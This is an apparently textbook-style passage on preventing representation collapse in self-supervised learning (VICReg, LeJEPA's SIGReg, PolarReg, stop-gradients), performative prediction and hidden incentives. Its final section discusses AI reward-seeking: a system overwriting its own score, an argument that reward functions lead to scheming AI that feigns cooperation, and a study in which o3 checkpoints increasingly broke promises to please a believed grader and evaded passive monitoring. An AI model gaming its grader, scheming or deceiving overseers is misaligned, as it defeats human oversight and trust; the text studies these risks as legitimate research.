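Adding a penalty for collapse to the loss is safer in one respect, because a constant embedding no longer has the lowest loss. Engineers would then have less need to monitor for collapse, but the protection depends on conditions that training doesn't always meet. Several methods add such a penalty, and some of them drop the predictor, the stop-gradient and the moving average. Most of the strongest image and video encoders still use a moving-average target.

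### Barlow Twins and VICReg

Barlow Twins, from 2021, embeds two views of every image in a batch. It computes C_ij, the correlation across the batch between coordinate i of the first view's embedding and coordinate j of the second's. The loss is

Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

The first sum is small if each coordinate agrees between views, and the second is small if different coordinates carry different information. To compute the correlations, the method subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A constant embedding therefore becomes all zeros, which makes every C_ij 0 and the loss equal to d, the number of coordinates. The loss is 0 when the views match and their coordinates are uncorrelated.

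VICReg, also from 2021, adds two penalties to the squared distance between the views and applies them to each branch:

variance penalty = (1/d) Σ_j max(0, 1 − std_j)

covariance penalty = (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} Cov_ij²

A constant embedding has distance and covariances of 0, but every standard deviation is also 0, so the variance penalty is at its maximum of about 1. The covariance penalty discourages dimensional collapse, which the variance penalty can miss. If every embedding is (s, s, s, s), with s equal to +1 or −1 at random, each standard deviation is 1 and the variance penalty is 0. But all 12 covariances between different coordinates are 1, so the covariance penalty is 3.

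### Why LeJEPA aims at a Gaussian

VICReg's penalties constrain only the variances and covariances of the embeddings. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) pushes their whole distribution towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction.

The argument for spreading embeddings evenly assumes that nobody knows in advance what they will be used for. If an engineer fits a linear model to the embeddings with a penalty on large coefficients, the penalty suppresses weak directions more than strong ones. Uneven spread therefore gives the model a larger bias on at least one task than even spread would. Without the penalty, uneven spread makes the coefficient estimates less certain, because their total variance is proportional to Σ 1/λ_k, where λ_k is the embeddings' variance in direction k. For two directions, variances of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, while 1.8 and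 0.2 give about 5.6.

The first result describes only the worst case, and a task that depends on the strong direction would do better with the uneven embeddings. The second result concerns only the coefficients. In a model without the penalty, stretching a direction changes its coefficient but leaves every prediction the same.

Even spread alone doesn't require a Gaussian. The argument for a Gaussian comes from analysing methods that predict a label by averaging the labels of nearby embeddings. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for a given overall spread, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the main term in the average squared bias of a nearest-neighbour method. For kernel methods, which weight neighbours by distance, the result covers only an upper bound on the bias.

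### How SIGReg tests a batch

LeJEPA's penalty, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), reduces a test in hundreds of dimensions to many tests in one dimension.

1. Draw random directions a of length 1. The recommended number is 1,024, with new directions at every training step.
2. Project each embedding z_j onto a direction, which gives one number per image, x_j = a · z_j.
3. Compare these N numbers with a standard normal distribution using the Epps–Pulley statistic:

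N ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt, where φ(t) = (1/N) Σ_j e^(itx_j)

4. Average the result over all directions.

The function φ is the empirical characteristic function, which describes the distribution of the numbers in terms of frequencies t. For a standard normal distribution, it equals e^(−t²/2). The weight w keeps the integral finite. A version of the Cramér–Wold theorem implies that if the projections onto every direction are standard normal, the embeddings follow an isotropic Gaussian.

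If every embedding is zero, φ(t) is 1 for all t. With the weight in LeJEPA's code, SIGReg is then about 0.41N for a batch of N, or 105 when N is 256. Any other constant embedding scores at least as high. A Gaussian sample scores about 1.06 on average at any batch size, so SIGReg easily detects complete collapse.

Balestriero and LeCun considered tests based on moments, such as the mean and variance, but no finite number of moments determines a distribution, and high moments have unstable gradients. With a test of only the mean and standard deviation, LeJEPA becomes VICReg in the limit of many directions. Such a test can't detect points arranged in an X if their covariance matrix is the identity. SIGReg unfolded such an X, hidden in two of several hundred dimensions, using at most 16 random directions per step. This shows that SIGReg is more precise, but an X isn't a collapsed embedding, so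 the experiment doesn't show that the extra precision is useful. Better evidence comes from *LeCellModel* (2026), a model of gene activity in single cells, which trained less stably and scored lower when VICReg replaced SIGReg.

The full loss is

(1 − λ) × (disagreement between views) + λ × SIGReg

The disagreement is the squared distance of each view's embedding from the average embedding of the image's large crops. The recommended λ is 0.05. Gradients flow through both the view's embedding and the average, and the method uses no predictor, stop-gradient or moving-average target.

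### LeJEPA with and without the usual parts

Balestriero and LeCun added the predictor and a moving average of the weights back to LeJEPA to test whether it needed them. The table gives linear-evaluation accuracy after 400 epochs on ImageNet-100, with a three-layer projector. ViT stands for vision transformer.

| Parts added | ResNet-50 | ViT-Small | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.9% | 81.1% | 80.4% |
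| Moving average | 83.5% | 84.1% | 80.5% |
| Predictor | 83.6% | 81.9% | 80.7% |
| Both | 82.8% | 82.6% | 79.8% |

No version collapsed. The moving average raised the ViT-Small's accuracy by three points, so it can help even when it isn't needed to prevent collapse. The projector, which LeJEPA keeps, mattered more. With a one-layer projector instead of a three-layer one, and neither part added, the ViT-Tiny's accuracy was only 71.8%.

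LeJEPA also needs less tuning to avoid collapse. Balestriero and LeCun trained about 50 small networks from eight families on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, tuning only the learning rate and weight decay, and all scored between 91.5% and 95%. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 and eight views per image, accuracy ranged from 76.7% to 84.3% for values of λ from 0.001 to 0.5. A poor choice of λ therefore lowers accuracy by several points, whereas removing the predictor from BYOL reduces it to chance.

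The loss is also more informative. Across training settings, its rank correlation with accuracy was about 0.85, and nearly 0.99 after a correction for λ. But these correlations compare different models. Within a single run in Kakati's experiments, LeJEPA's loss kept falling while the encoder lost information.

On the full ImageNet, LeJEPA reached 79% accuracy with a large vision transformer. Its results against I-JEPA on transfer to other datasets are mixed, although Balestriero and LeCun write that it consistently outperforms I-JEPA. Averaged over eight datasets with all labels, a LeJEPA model with 304 million parameters scored 79.5%, compared with 78.5% for an I-JEPA model with 632 million and 80.7% for an improved I-JEPA. With one labelled example per class, the same LeJEPA model was slightly behind both. It had trained for a third as many epochs, so it took less compute to train.

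### Evidence that LeJEPA misses its target

A year after LeJEPA appeared, Das and Chaudhari (2026) argued in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg enforces its target weakly and that the target itself is wrong.

For the first claim, they built batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions, confined to a random subspace, and adjusted the embeddings to minimize SIGReg. At the usual 5% significance level, the test accepted as Gaussian every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32. With 256-dimensional embeddings, it accepted a batch in which three quarters of the dimensions had collapsed.

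Using more directions doesn't help. If the embeddings fill only r of d dimensions, their variance differs from one random direction to another, and these differences have a variance of

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

Even in a true Gaussian batch of N embeddings, the measured variance along a direction fluctuates by chance, with a variance of about 2/N. For d = 64, r = 48 and N = 256, the variance from collapse is 0.010 and the variance from chance is 0.008, so the two are hard to distinguish. A batch of 1,024 lowers the variance from chance to 0.002, and SIGReg did reject the collapsed batches at that size.

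These batches were a hard case because Das and Chaudhari optimised each one to pass the test, whereas a real encoder has to produce every batch with the same weights. With the weight used in LeJEPA's code, their formula gives a SIGReg value about 29% higher for ordinary random samples from 48 dimensions than for a true Gaussian. That difference is easy to miss in one batch but can still guide training over thousands of steps.

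Training approaches LeJEPA's target slowly. On Tiny-ImageNet, Das and Chaudhari tracked the participation ratio, a count of the dimensions in use. It was 22.6 after 40 epochs and only about 40 after 200, compared with 64 for the target.

Their second claim is that SIGReg conflicts with the other half of the loss. If all views of image i have embeddings of the same length ρ_i, the disagreement term is proportional to

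Σ_i ρ_i² D_i

where D_i measures how much the views differ in direction. Suppose two images have D values of 0.1 and 0.4, and the available squared lengths are 81 and 49. The sum is 27.7 if the more ambiguous image gets the shorter embedding and 37.3 if it gets the longer one. The disagreement term therefore favours short embeddings for ambiguous images. In an isotropic Gaussian, length has to be independent of direction, so the two terms conflict whenever some directions contain more ambiguous images than others. In trained LeJEPA encoders, embeddings did get shorter the further they pointed from the centre of their class.

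### PolarReg

Das and Chaudhari's replacement, PolarReg, requires the embeddings' lengths to be distributed as in a Gaussian sample and the angles between them to be distributed like those between random directions. Unlike a Gaussian, it lets length depend on direction. This still excludes collapse, because if both conditions hold exactly, the embeddings' variance in every direction is within about 2/√d of 1, or between 0.875 and 1.125 for 256 dimensions.

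Their results on ImageNet-100 support both criticisms. After 100 epochs, SIGReg scored 78.9%. A version that enforced all three properties more precisely scored 80.0%, and dropping the requirement that length and direction be independent raised this to 81.0%. The final form of PolarReg scored 82.4%.

That final form computes a slightly better position for each embedding and pulls the embedding towards it, with a stop-gradient on the new position. The stop-gradient has a different role here than in SimSiam. The resulting gradient is, to a first approximation, the gradient of the explicit penalty on lengths and angles, so the penalty prevents the collapse.

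PolarReg also needed less memory than SIGReg, 0.14 GB compared with 34 GB for a batch of 2,048. Das and Chaudhari gave SIGReg 4,096 directions in this test, four times the recommended number, so the difference should usually be smaller.

### Accuracy against moving-average methods

Das and Chaudhari also list ImageNet results for older methods. All the encoders in the next table are vision transformers of the same size (ViT-B/16). VISReg is a variant of LeJEPA, and iBOT extends DINO by also predicting hidden patches.

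| Method | Main protection against collapse | Epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | SIGReg | 100 | 72.1% |
| PolarReg | Penalty on lengths and angles | 100 | 75.5% |
| VISReg | Penalty on random projections | 400 | 75.7% |
| PolarReg | Penalty on lengths and angles | 400 | 76.7% |
| DINO | Moving-average target, centring and sharpening | 400 | 78.2% |
| iBOT | Same as DINO | 400 | 79.8% |

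Methods with an explicit penalty still perform worse than DINO and iBOT, both published in 2021. The training recipes also differ in other ways, so the penalty isn't the only cause of the gap.

De Melo Costa and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in their short ImageNet pilot, described earlier. They added SIGReg to I-JEPA, or their identity-biased predictor, or both, and trained each version with five random seeds.

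| Method | Accuracy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 25.2% | 107 |
| With SIGReg | 29.2% | 186 |
| With the identity-biased predictor | 31.7% | 189 |
| With both | 32.2% | 207 |

Changing the predictor's initialization helped more than adding the SIGReg penalty to the loss. The two gave almost the same effective rank, so the 2.5-point difference between them must come from something that rank doesn't measure. Combining them gained only 0.5 points, about as much as results varied between seeds.

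This pilot doesn't reproduce LeJEPA, because it added SIGReg to I-JEPA and kept I-JEPA's predictor and moving-average target. The baseline also had not completely collapsed, so the pilot measures how much the penalty improves a working method under a short schedule.

Leading systems also tend to use moving averages. Li and colleagues' September 2025 comparison lists moving-average targets for the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 and the video encoder V-JEPA 2. DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2.1, the successors to DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2, kept the moving average. Ponce and colleagues write that methods based on decorrelation often do worse than those with a stop-gradient or moving average. They add that VICReg and Barlow Twins had not yet proved successful for recognising actions in video.

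### Frozen targets

Freezing the target also removes the incentive to collapse, without adding a penalty to the loss. Li and colleagues do this in SALT, the video method described earlier, whose target is an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden pixels.

SALT also used 42% less computation than V-JEPA 2, including the training of its target network, when both had 600-million-parameter encoders and trained on the same 3.6 million videos. It scored 75.4% on the motion benchmark SSv2, compared with 73.4% for V-JEPA 2, and 86.0% on Kinetics-400, compared with 84.6%. Much of the saving comes from using a small target network, since one with 300 million parameters was enough to train a two-billion-parameter encoder.

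Because the target is fixed, a lower loss means a better prediction of the same thing. Among encoders trained against the same target network, the loss explained 95% of the variation in accuracy. But neither the target network's own loss nor its effective rank predicted how good the resulting encoder would be, so choosing the target network is still guesswork. Freezing the target doesn't ensure good features either, since BYOL's accuracy was low with a frozen random target.

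### A proof that the minimum is not collapsed

Sansone, Lebailly and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, give one of the most explicit guarantees. Their method compares each embedding with a fixed set of c random codes and turns the similarities into probabilities. If p_ij is the probability of code j for one view of image i, and p′_ij is the probability for the other view, the loss for n images is

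−(β/n) Σ_i Σ_j p_ij log p′_ij − (1/c) Σ_j log( (1/n) Σ_i p_ij )

The first term is lowest when the encoder assigns both views of an image to the same code with probability near one. The second is lowest when the encoder uses all codes equally across the batch. A constant encoder can satisfy either condition but not both. If it assigns every image to one code, the others go unused, and if it spreads its probability evenly over the codes, no code gets a probability near one.

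Sansone and colleagues prove that every global minimum assigns an equal share of the images to each code. They also calculate the loss at that minimum, so a network whose loss reaches this value is known not to have collapsed. They argue that the design also prevents dimensional collapse if there are enough codes. The proof assumes an encoder flexible enough to produce any output, and the guarantee against collapse applies only if training reaches the minimum.

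### When optimisation fails

In LeJEPA, whether collapse is a poor solution depends on λ. With a batch of 256 and λ = 0.05, an encoder that outputs zero for everything has a loss of about 5.2. Even an encoder that produced unrelated Gaussian noise for each of eight views, two of them large crops, would have a loss of only 1.2. With λ = 0.001, the constant encoder's loss drops to 0.10, which is lower than that of any encoder whose views disagree by more than about 0.1 per coordinate. The run with λ = 0.001 still reached 76.7%, so training can avoid collapse even with such a weak penalty.

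A high loss at collapse doesn't force training to leave it, either. If all embeddings are exactly zero, the gradients of VICReg and SIGReg with respect to them are zero too. The penalties take effect only once the embeddings differ slightly, and they must then outweigh the forces that shrink those differences. In De Melo Costa and colleagues' linear model, SIGReg with strength ρ lowers the threshold for escape from μ > 1 to

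μ > 1 − ρ/p²

In their earlier example with a predictor of 1.6 and μ = 0.5, a mode escapes only if ρ exceeds 1.28. With a weaker penalty, the collapsed state stays stable.

In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026) often saw LeJEPA collapse on time series, while DINO was stable with its usual alterations. They got LeJEPA to work by changing the views to add noise to the fine detail of a series while preserving its slower trends. They don't establish whether the original views made collapse the better solution or only made a good solution hard to reach.

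### Varied but useless embeddings

Penalties on the distribution of embeddings also can't ensure that the embeddings mean anything. Sansone and colleagues' certificate would still be valid if an encoder sorted the training images into equal groups at random and gave each group its own code. Label-free measures have a similar weakness, since they can give good scores to shuffled embeddings.

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* proves a similar result for SIGReg. The penalty constrains the overall distribution of embeddings, not the relation between an embedding and its context. The paper constructs embeddings for which both the SIGReg penalty and the information a context's embedding carries about the text to be predicted shrink to zero. LeJEPA's disagreement term would penalise many such solutions, but not those that keep only stable, irrelevant features, such as a video's fixed background.

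An embedding can also be useful for one task and harmful for another. In Major and colleagues' tests with linear models on frozen encoders, LeJEPA had the highest accuracy on five of nine classification datasets. For forecasting, its error was up to 101% higher than that of an encoder with random weights.

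## What does a loss's best solution tell us about the trained network?

A constant encoder minimises the BYOL and SimSiam losses, but training rarely produces one. The two methods are counterexamples to the common inference that training will produce whichever solution has the lowest loss. Inferring from a series of healthy runs that training will always avoid collapse is also a mistake. Each inference is sound under certain conditions, but those conditions are quite different.

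### Inferring the network from the minimum

We can predict a property of the trained network from a loss's global minima if training follows the gradient of that loss, gets close to a global minimum, and every global minimum has that property. With the full gradient, the two-weight model meets these conditions and always collapses. With a stop-gradient, the updates don't follow the gradient of any loss, so we can infer little from the minimum about where training leads.

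Whether training reaches a global minimum can depend on the network's size. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) gives an example with ReLU units in which a small network very probably ends at a local minimum, while a large enough one very probably reaches a global minimum. A prediction based on the global minimum can therefore be wrong for a small network but right for a larger one.

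Even when training drives the loss to its lowest value, many solutions may share that value. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate. As the weights grow, the usual classification loss approaches zero for every separating boundary, so its limit doesn't favour any one of them. From any starting point, gradient descent still approaches the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. According to *Position* (2026), the result extends to some deep networks.

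The boundary that training reaches depends on the optimiser. Suppose one class has a single example at (2, 1) and the other has one at (−2, −1). Starting from zero, gradient descent ends with weights in the direction (2, 1). Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step, ends in the direction (1, 0). Both drive the loss to zero, but they classify a new example at (−1, 4) differently, since it scores 2 with the weights (2, 1) and −1 with (1, 0). Soudry and colleagues point out that switching to Adam, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes, also changes the boundary.

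We also can't tell from the loss when this preference has taken effect. After t steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the direction of the weights and its limit has shrunk only in proportion to 1/log t. After a million steps, 1/t is 0.000001 and 1/log t is about 0.07.

### Bad minima close to the starting point

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) looked for poor solutions that ordinary training misses. They first trained image classifiers on randomly assigned labels, using several copies of each image with some pixels blanked out. They then trained the same networks on the correct labels. The next table gives test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every version classified at least 99.99% of its training images correctly.

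| Added to plain gradient descent | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Cropped and flipped images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Weight decay and altered images | 94.7% | 94.2% |

The poor solution was closer to the random starting weights than the solution that plain gradient descent found from a random start. The distances were 0.88 and 0.95, relative to the length of the final weights. Distance therefore doesn't explain why ordinary training misses the poor solution. The starting weights matter because plain gradient descent moved only about 0.2 from the bad start before it fitted the correct labels.

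Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas emphasise explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which raises the loss at bad solutions and so pushes training to leave them. The momentum result fits this explanation less well. Momentum, which carries each step partly in the direction of earlier steps, almost closed the gap on its own without changing the loss. Both the loss and the optimiser can evidently steer training away from a bad minimum.

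### Inferring the future from past runs

Within a single run, past success is good evidence that training will keep avoiding collapse if the weights have entered the basin of attraction of a useful solution and the update rule, settings and data stay the same. In the earlier one-mode example with a weight decay of 0.1, a mode that starts at 0.15 grows to 0.683. Raising the weight decay to 0.15 near the start raises the threshold for avoiding collapse to 0.2, so the mode collapses. Making the same change after the mode has reached 0.683 only lowers it to 0.6. A weight decay above 0.2 collapses the mode at either stage.

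We can be less certain about real runs, because nobody can see where a basin ends in a deep network. When V-JEPA 2.1 was trained further on videos of people, training appeared to go well for 90 epochs before the embeddings deteriorated.

Healthy training runs are evidence only about new runs of the same recipe, with starting weights drawn in the same way. Healthy SimSiam runs with a ResNet-50, for example, would not have shown how it behaves with a ResNet-18, however many there were. Even for the same recipe, a short record is weak evidence, because a recipe that collapses in 14% of runs still has about a 5% chance of producing 20 healthy runs in a row.

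### A forecast that changes its own outcome

A stop-gradient has a similar effect in forecasting. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that a town's shops will run out of flour, and the announcement makes people buy more. The true probability of a shortage is then

q = 0.2 + 0.5p

If the forecaster's loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome (1 for a shortage, 0 for none), its expected value is

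q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p

The same error is the sum of q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and (p − q)², which measures how inaccurate the forecast is.

| Forecast p | True probability q | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

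Fully optimising the forecast means announcing a 0% chance of a shortage, even though the chance is then 20%. This forecast has the lowest expected error because it calms buyers, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A constant encoder lowers its loss in the same way, by making its own target easier to predict.

A stop-gradient rule treats q as a constant when it updates p. The slope is then

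2(p − q) = p − 0.4

so the forecast settles at 0.4, where it is accurate. The full slope is 0.1 everywhere, which always pushes p down. The difference between the two, 0.5 − p, is the effect of the forecast on the outcome, and the stop-gradient removes it.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data it brings about, and performatively stable if retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. In the flour example, a forecast of 0 is optimal and a forecast of 0.4 is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which here means predicting shortages better, from steering, which means changing how likely they are. The stop-gradient removes the incentive to steer, but the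 forecast still influences buyers.

Full optimisation can also make a forecast too extreme. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a coin's bias depends on the forecast. With suitable numbers, the optimal forecast is 83%, but the resulting true probability is only 77%. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches the probability it produces.

### When stable forecasts help

Retraining is one way to find a stable forecast. A flour forecaster who starts at 0 and always announces the shortage rate that followed the last announcement would next announce 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, approaching 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may not converge. If announcing p led to a shortage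 rate of 1 − p, a forecaster who started at 0.2 would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, though small stop-gradient steps would settle at 0.5.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any algorithm that learns from a stream of data with sublinear regret converges to performative stability. Sublinear regret means that the algorithm's average disadvantage against the best alternative in hindsight shrinks to zero.

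*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) applies these ideas to an AI system that answers questions with probabilities. The paper shows that if the scoring rule rewards honest reports of any fixed probability, the system's stable forecasts are exactly the accurate ones, those with p = q. Treutlein and Hudson prefer such a system to one that optimises its influence, because its reports match its beliefs and it doesn't choose among accurate forecasts to serve a goal.

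Accuracy doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because more than one forecast may be accurate. If q is 3p² − 2p³, the forecasts 0, 0.5 and 1 are all accurate. Under the stop-gradient rule, a forecast that starts at 0.45 falls to 0 and one that starts at 0.55 rises to 1. The starting point determines whether the shops run out of flour, just as it determines whether a mode collapses.

A stable forecast can even have the highest possible loss. If an event's probability q is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the forecast, the stop-gradient rule settles at 0.5. The expected error there is 0.25, compared with 0.10 for a forecast of 0 or 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes stability in such cases as "a vacuous guarantee of performance". That is fair if the goal is low error, but 0.5 is still the right answer for someone who wants the forecast to match the event's probability.

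### Optimisers that put the incentive back

A stop-gradient blocks one way the loss can influence the weights, but there may be others. Treutlein and Hudson warn that training methods which try out forecasts and reinforce the ones that score well would again find the performatively optimal forecasts. In the flour example, the average error is 0.20 after announcing 0 and 0.24 after announcing 0.4, so such a method would learn to announce 0 without computing the blocked gradient.

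Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated the problem with small tests. In one, a network predicts two random numbers that both average zero. A prediction above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict at the next step. A network trained by ordinary gradient descent predicts about zero for both, as intended, because each update depends only on the current error.

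They then added population-based training, which trains several networks in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and varies their learning rates. The loss was unchanged, but with large populations the networks often made less accurate current predictions in ways that made later predictions easier, because the selection step favoured networks that had already made their own task easier.

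In the second test, an action called defection raises an agent's current reward by 0.5 and lowers its next one by 1. Agents trained to maximise only the current reward should always defect, and with a simple learning rule they almost always did. Population-based training often made them cooperate. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also produced cooperation in three of five runs without any outer selection. The Q-learning agents usually repeated their last action, so when they cooperated, they had mostly cooperated the step before as well, and this led them to overestimate the immediate value of cooperating.

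Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own past influence, brought the results of both tests almost back to normal. The same method didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests change faster and further.

The same problem could affect SimSiam if someone automated the choice of settings by keeping the run with the lowest loss. This search would select the collapsed version without a stop-gradient, and it could favour collapsed runs even if every candidate had a stop-gradient. It would minimise the original loss by choosing between runs, so the loss's minimum would again be a good guide to the result.

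### Does training on reward produce a system that seeks reward?

AI safety researchers have a similar dispute about whether training a system for high reward, as reinforcement learning does, would produce one that cares only about reward. Such a system might seize control of whatever assigns the reward, for example by overwriting its own score.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training with reward generally would not produce a reward optimiser. Turner defines this as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. On Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training mostly strengthens computations about rubbish. The robot may later discover that pressing a button also produces reward, but by then it has other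 goals and little reason to press it.

One objection is that training selects for agents with high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing humans who pursue only that. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Turner adds that theorems guaranteeing a reward-maximising policy assume far more exploration than a real system could survive.

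Turner later restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without planning ahead, and acknowledged not having analysed language models trained on text before reinforcement learning. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it may reason about them from the start of reinforcement learning, and reward could then strengthen that reasoning.

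Critics also dispute the general claim. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that almost every reward function in the literature would eventually lead to AI that appears cooperative while looking for chances to cause serious harm.

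Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that several motivations can earn the maximum reward in training: seeking reward itself, seeking long-term power that depends on being selected, or a mixture of narrower drives that together produce the right behaviour. Which one emerges also depends on what the model had learned before and which motivations are simpler to represent. Training is unlikely to reach the maximum, so a motivation that earns slightly less may survive. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the original account leaves out how a system's own reflection might change its motivations.

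*Physics of RL* (2026) tries to treat the question as one about training dynamics. In its toy model, reasoning about reward competes with task-specific skills. If such reasoning has an initial advantage and transfers well between tasks, more varied training lets it become dominant even when it is rare at the start. The model assumes that the two kinds of skill are independent, and nobody has yet tested it on language models. Geodesic has also used a toy model to study how the starting model affects the result, including rich-get-richer effects.

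The best recent evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 language model that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise.

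| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the model's beliefs about the grader mattered far more late in training. The model also increasingly sided with the grader, on average, across 14 coding evaluations with harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use.

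This is strong evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning leaves a model indifferent to its grader. It doesn't test Turner's narrower claim, because the model that broke its promise still completed the task, and nobody offered it reward for not completing the task. The rise during training also doesn't show that more training would produce a pure reward optimiser. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

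### Assurance from the loss and from the dynamics

Engineers can argue in two ways that a network won't collapse. They can point to a loss that penalizes collapse, as LeJEPA's does, or to updates that lead away from collapse, as in SimSiam.

| | Assurance from the loss | Assurance from the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Training reaches a low loss, and the loss penalises every failure that matters | The update rule, starting weights, settings and data stay within the tested range |
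| Change of optimiser | Safe if the new optimiser reaches a similarly low loss | Can remove the protection, even with the same loss |
| Change of scale | Small batches can hide collapsed dimensions from the penalty | A smaller network or a longer run can collapse |
| Change of code | An error in the penalty, or too little weight on it | A gradient that leaks into the target |
| Monitoring | Each part of the loss separately, plus tests for information the penalty ignores | Spread and effective rank throughout training, with new tests after every change |

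If a loss's minimum is known not to be collapsed, better optimisation gives us more reason to expect that the trained network won't collapse, because training gets closer to that minimum. If we are relying on the training dynamics to prevent collapse, better optimisation can give us less reason to expect this, because collapse still minimises the original loss and a more powerful optimiser may find it.

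The flour forecast shows what each kind of protection costs. Suppose the forecaster fully optimises the expected error plus a penalty k(p − q)² for inaccuracy. The best forecast is then

p = 0.4 − 0.2/k

for k above 0.5, and 0 for smaller values. With k = 1 the forecast is 0.2, and with k = 10 it is 0.38. The penalty works with any optimiser that finds the minimum, including one that tries out forecasts, but it never makes the forecast fully accurate. It also requires an estimate of q, which the forecaster may not have. The stop-gradient reaches exactly 0.4 and needs only observed outcomes, but deleting it from the code sends the forecast to 0.

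That deletion would also lower the average loss, so an engineer who watched only the loss would mistake it for an improvement. Anyone relying on the training dynamics to prevent collapse therefore needs tests that can fail even when the loss looks good. For SimSiam, one test could check that no gradient reaches the target, and another could train a small network with each new version of the code and measure the spread of its embeddings. Krueger and colleagues' tests serve the same purpose for hidden incentives, using settings simple enough that a learner able to exploit the incentive almost certainly will.

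Passive monitoring can't always show whether a model follows its grader or its developers, because its behavior is the same either way when the grader and developers agree. Højmark and colleagues had to change the model's beliefs to tell the difference.
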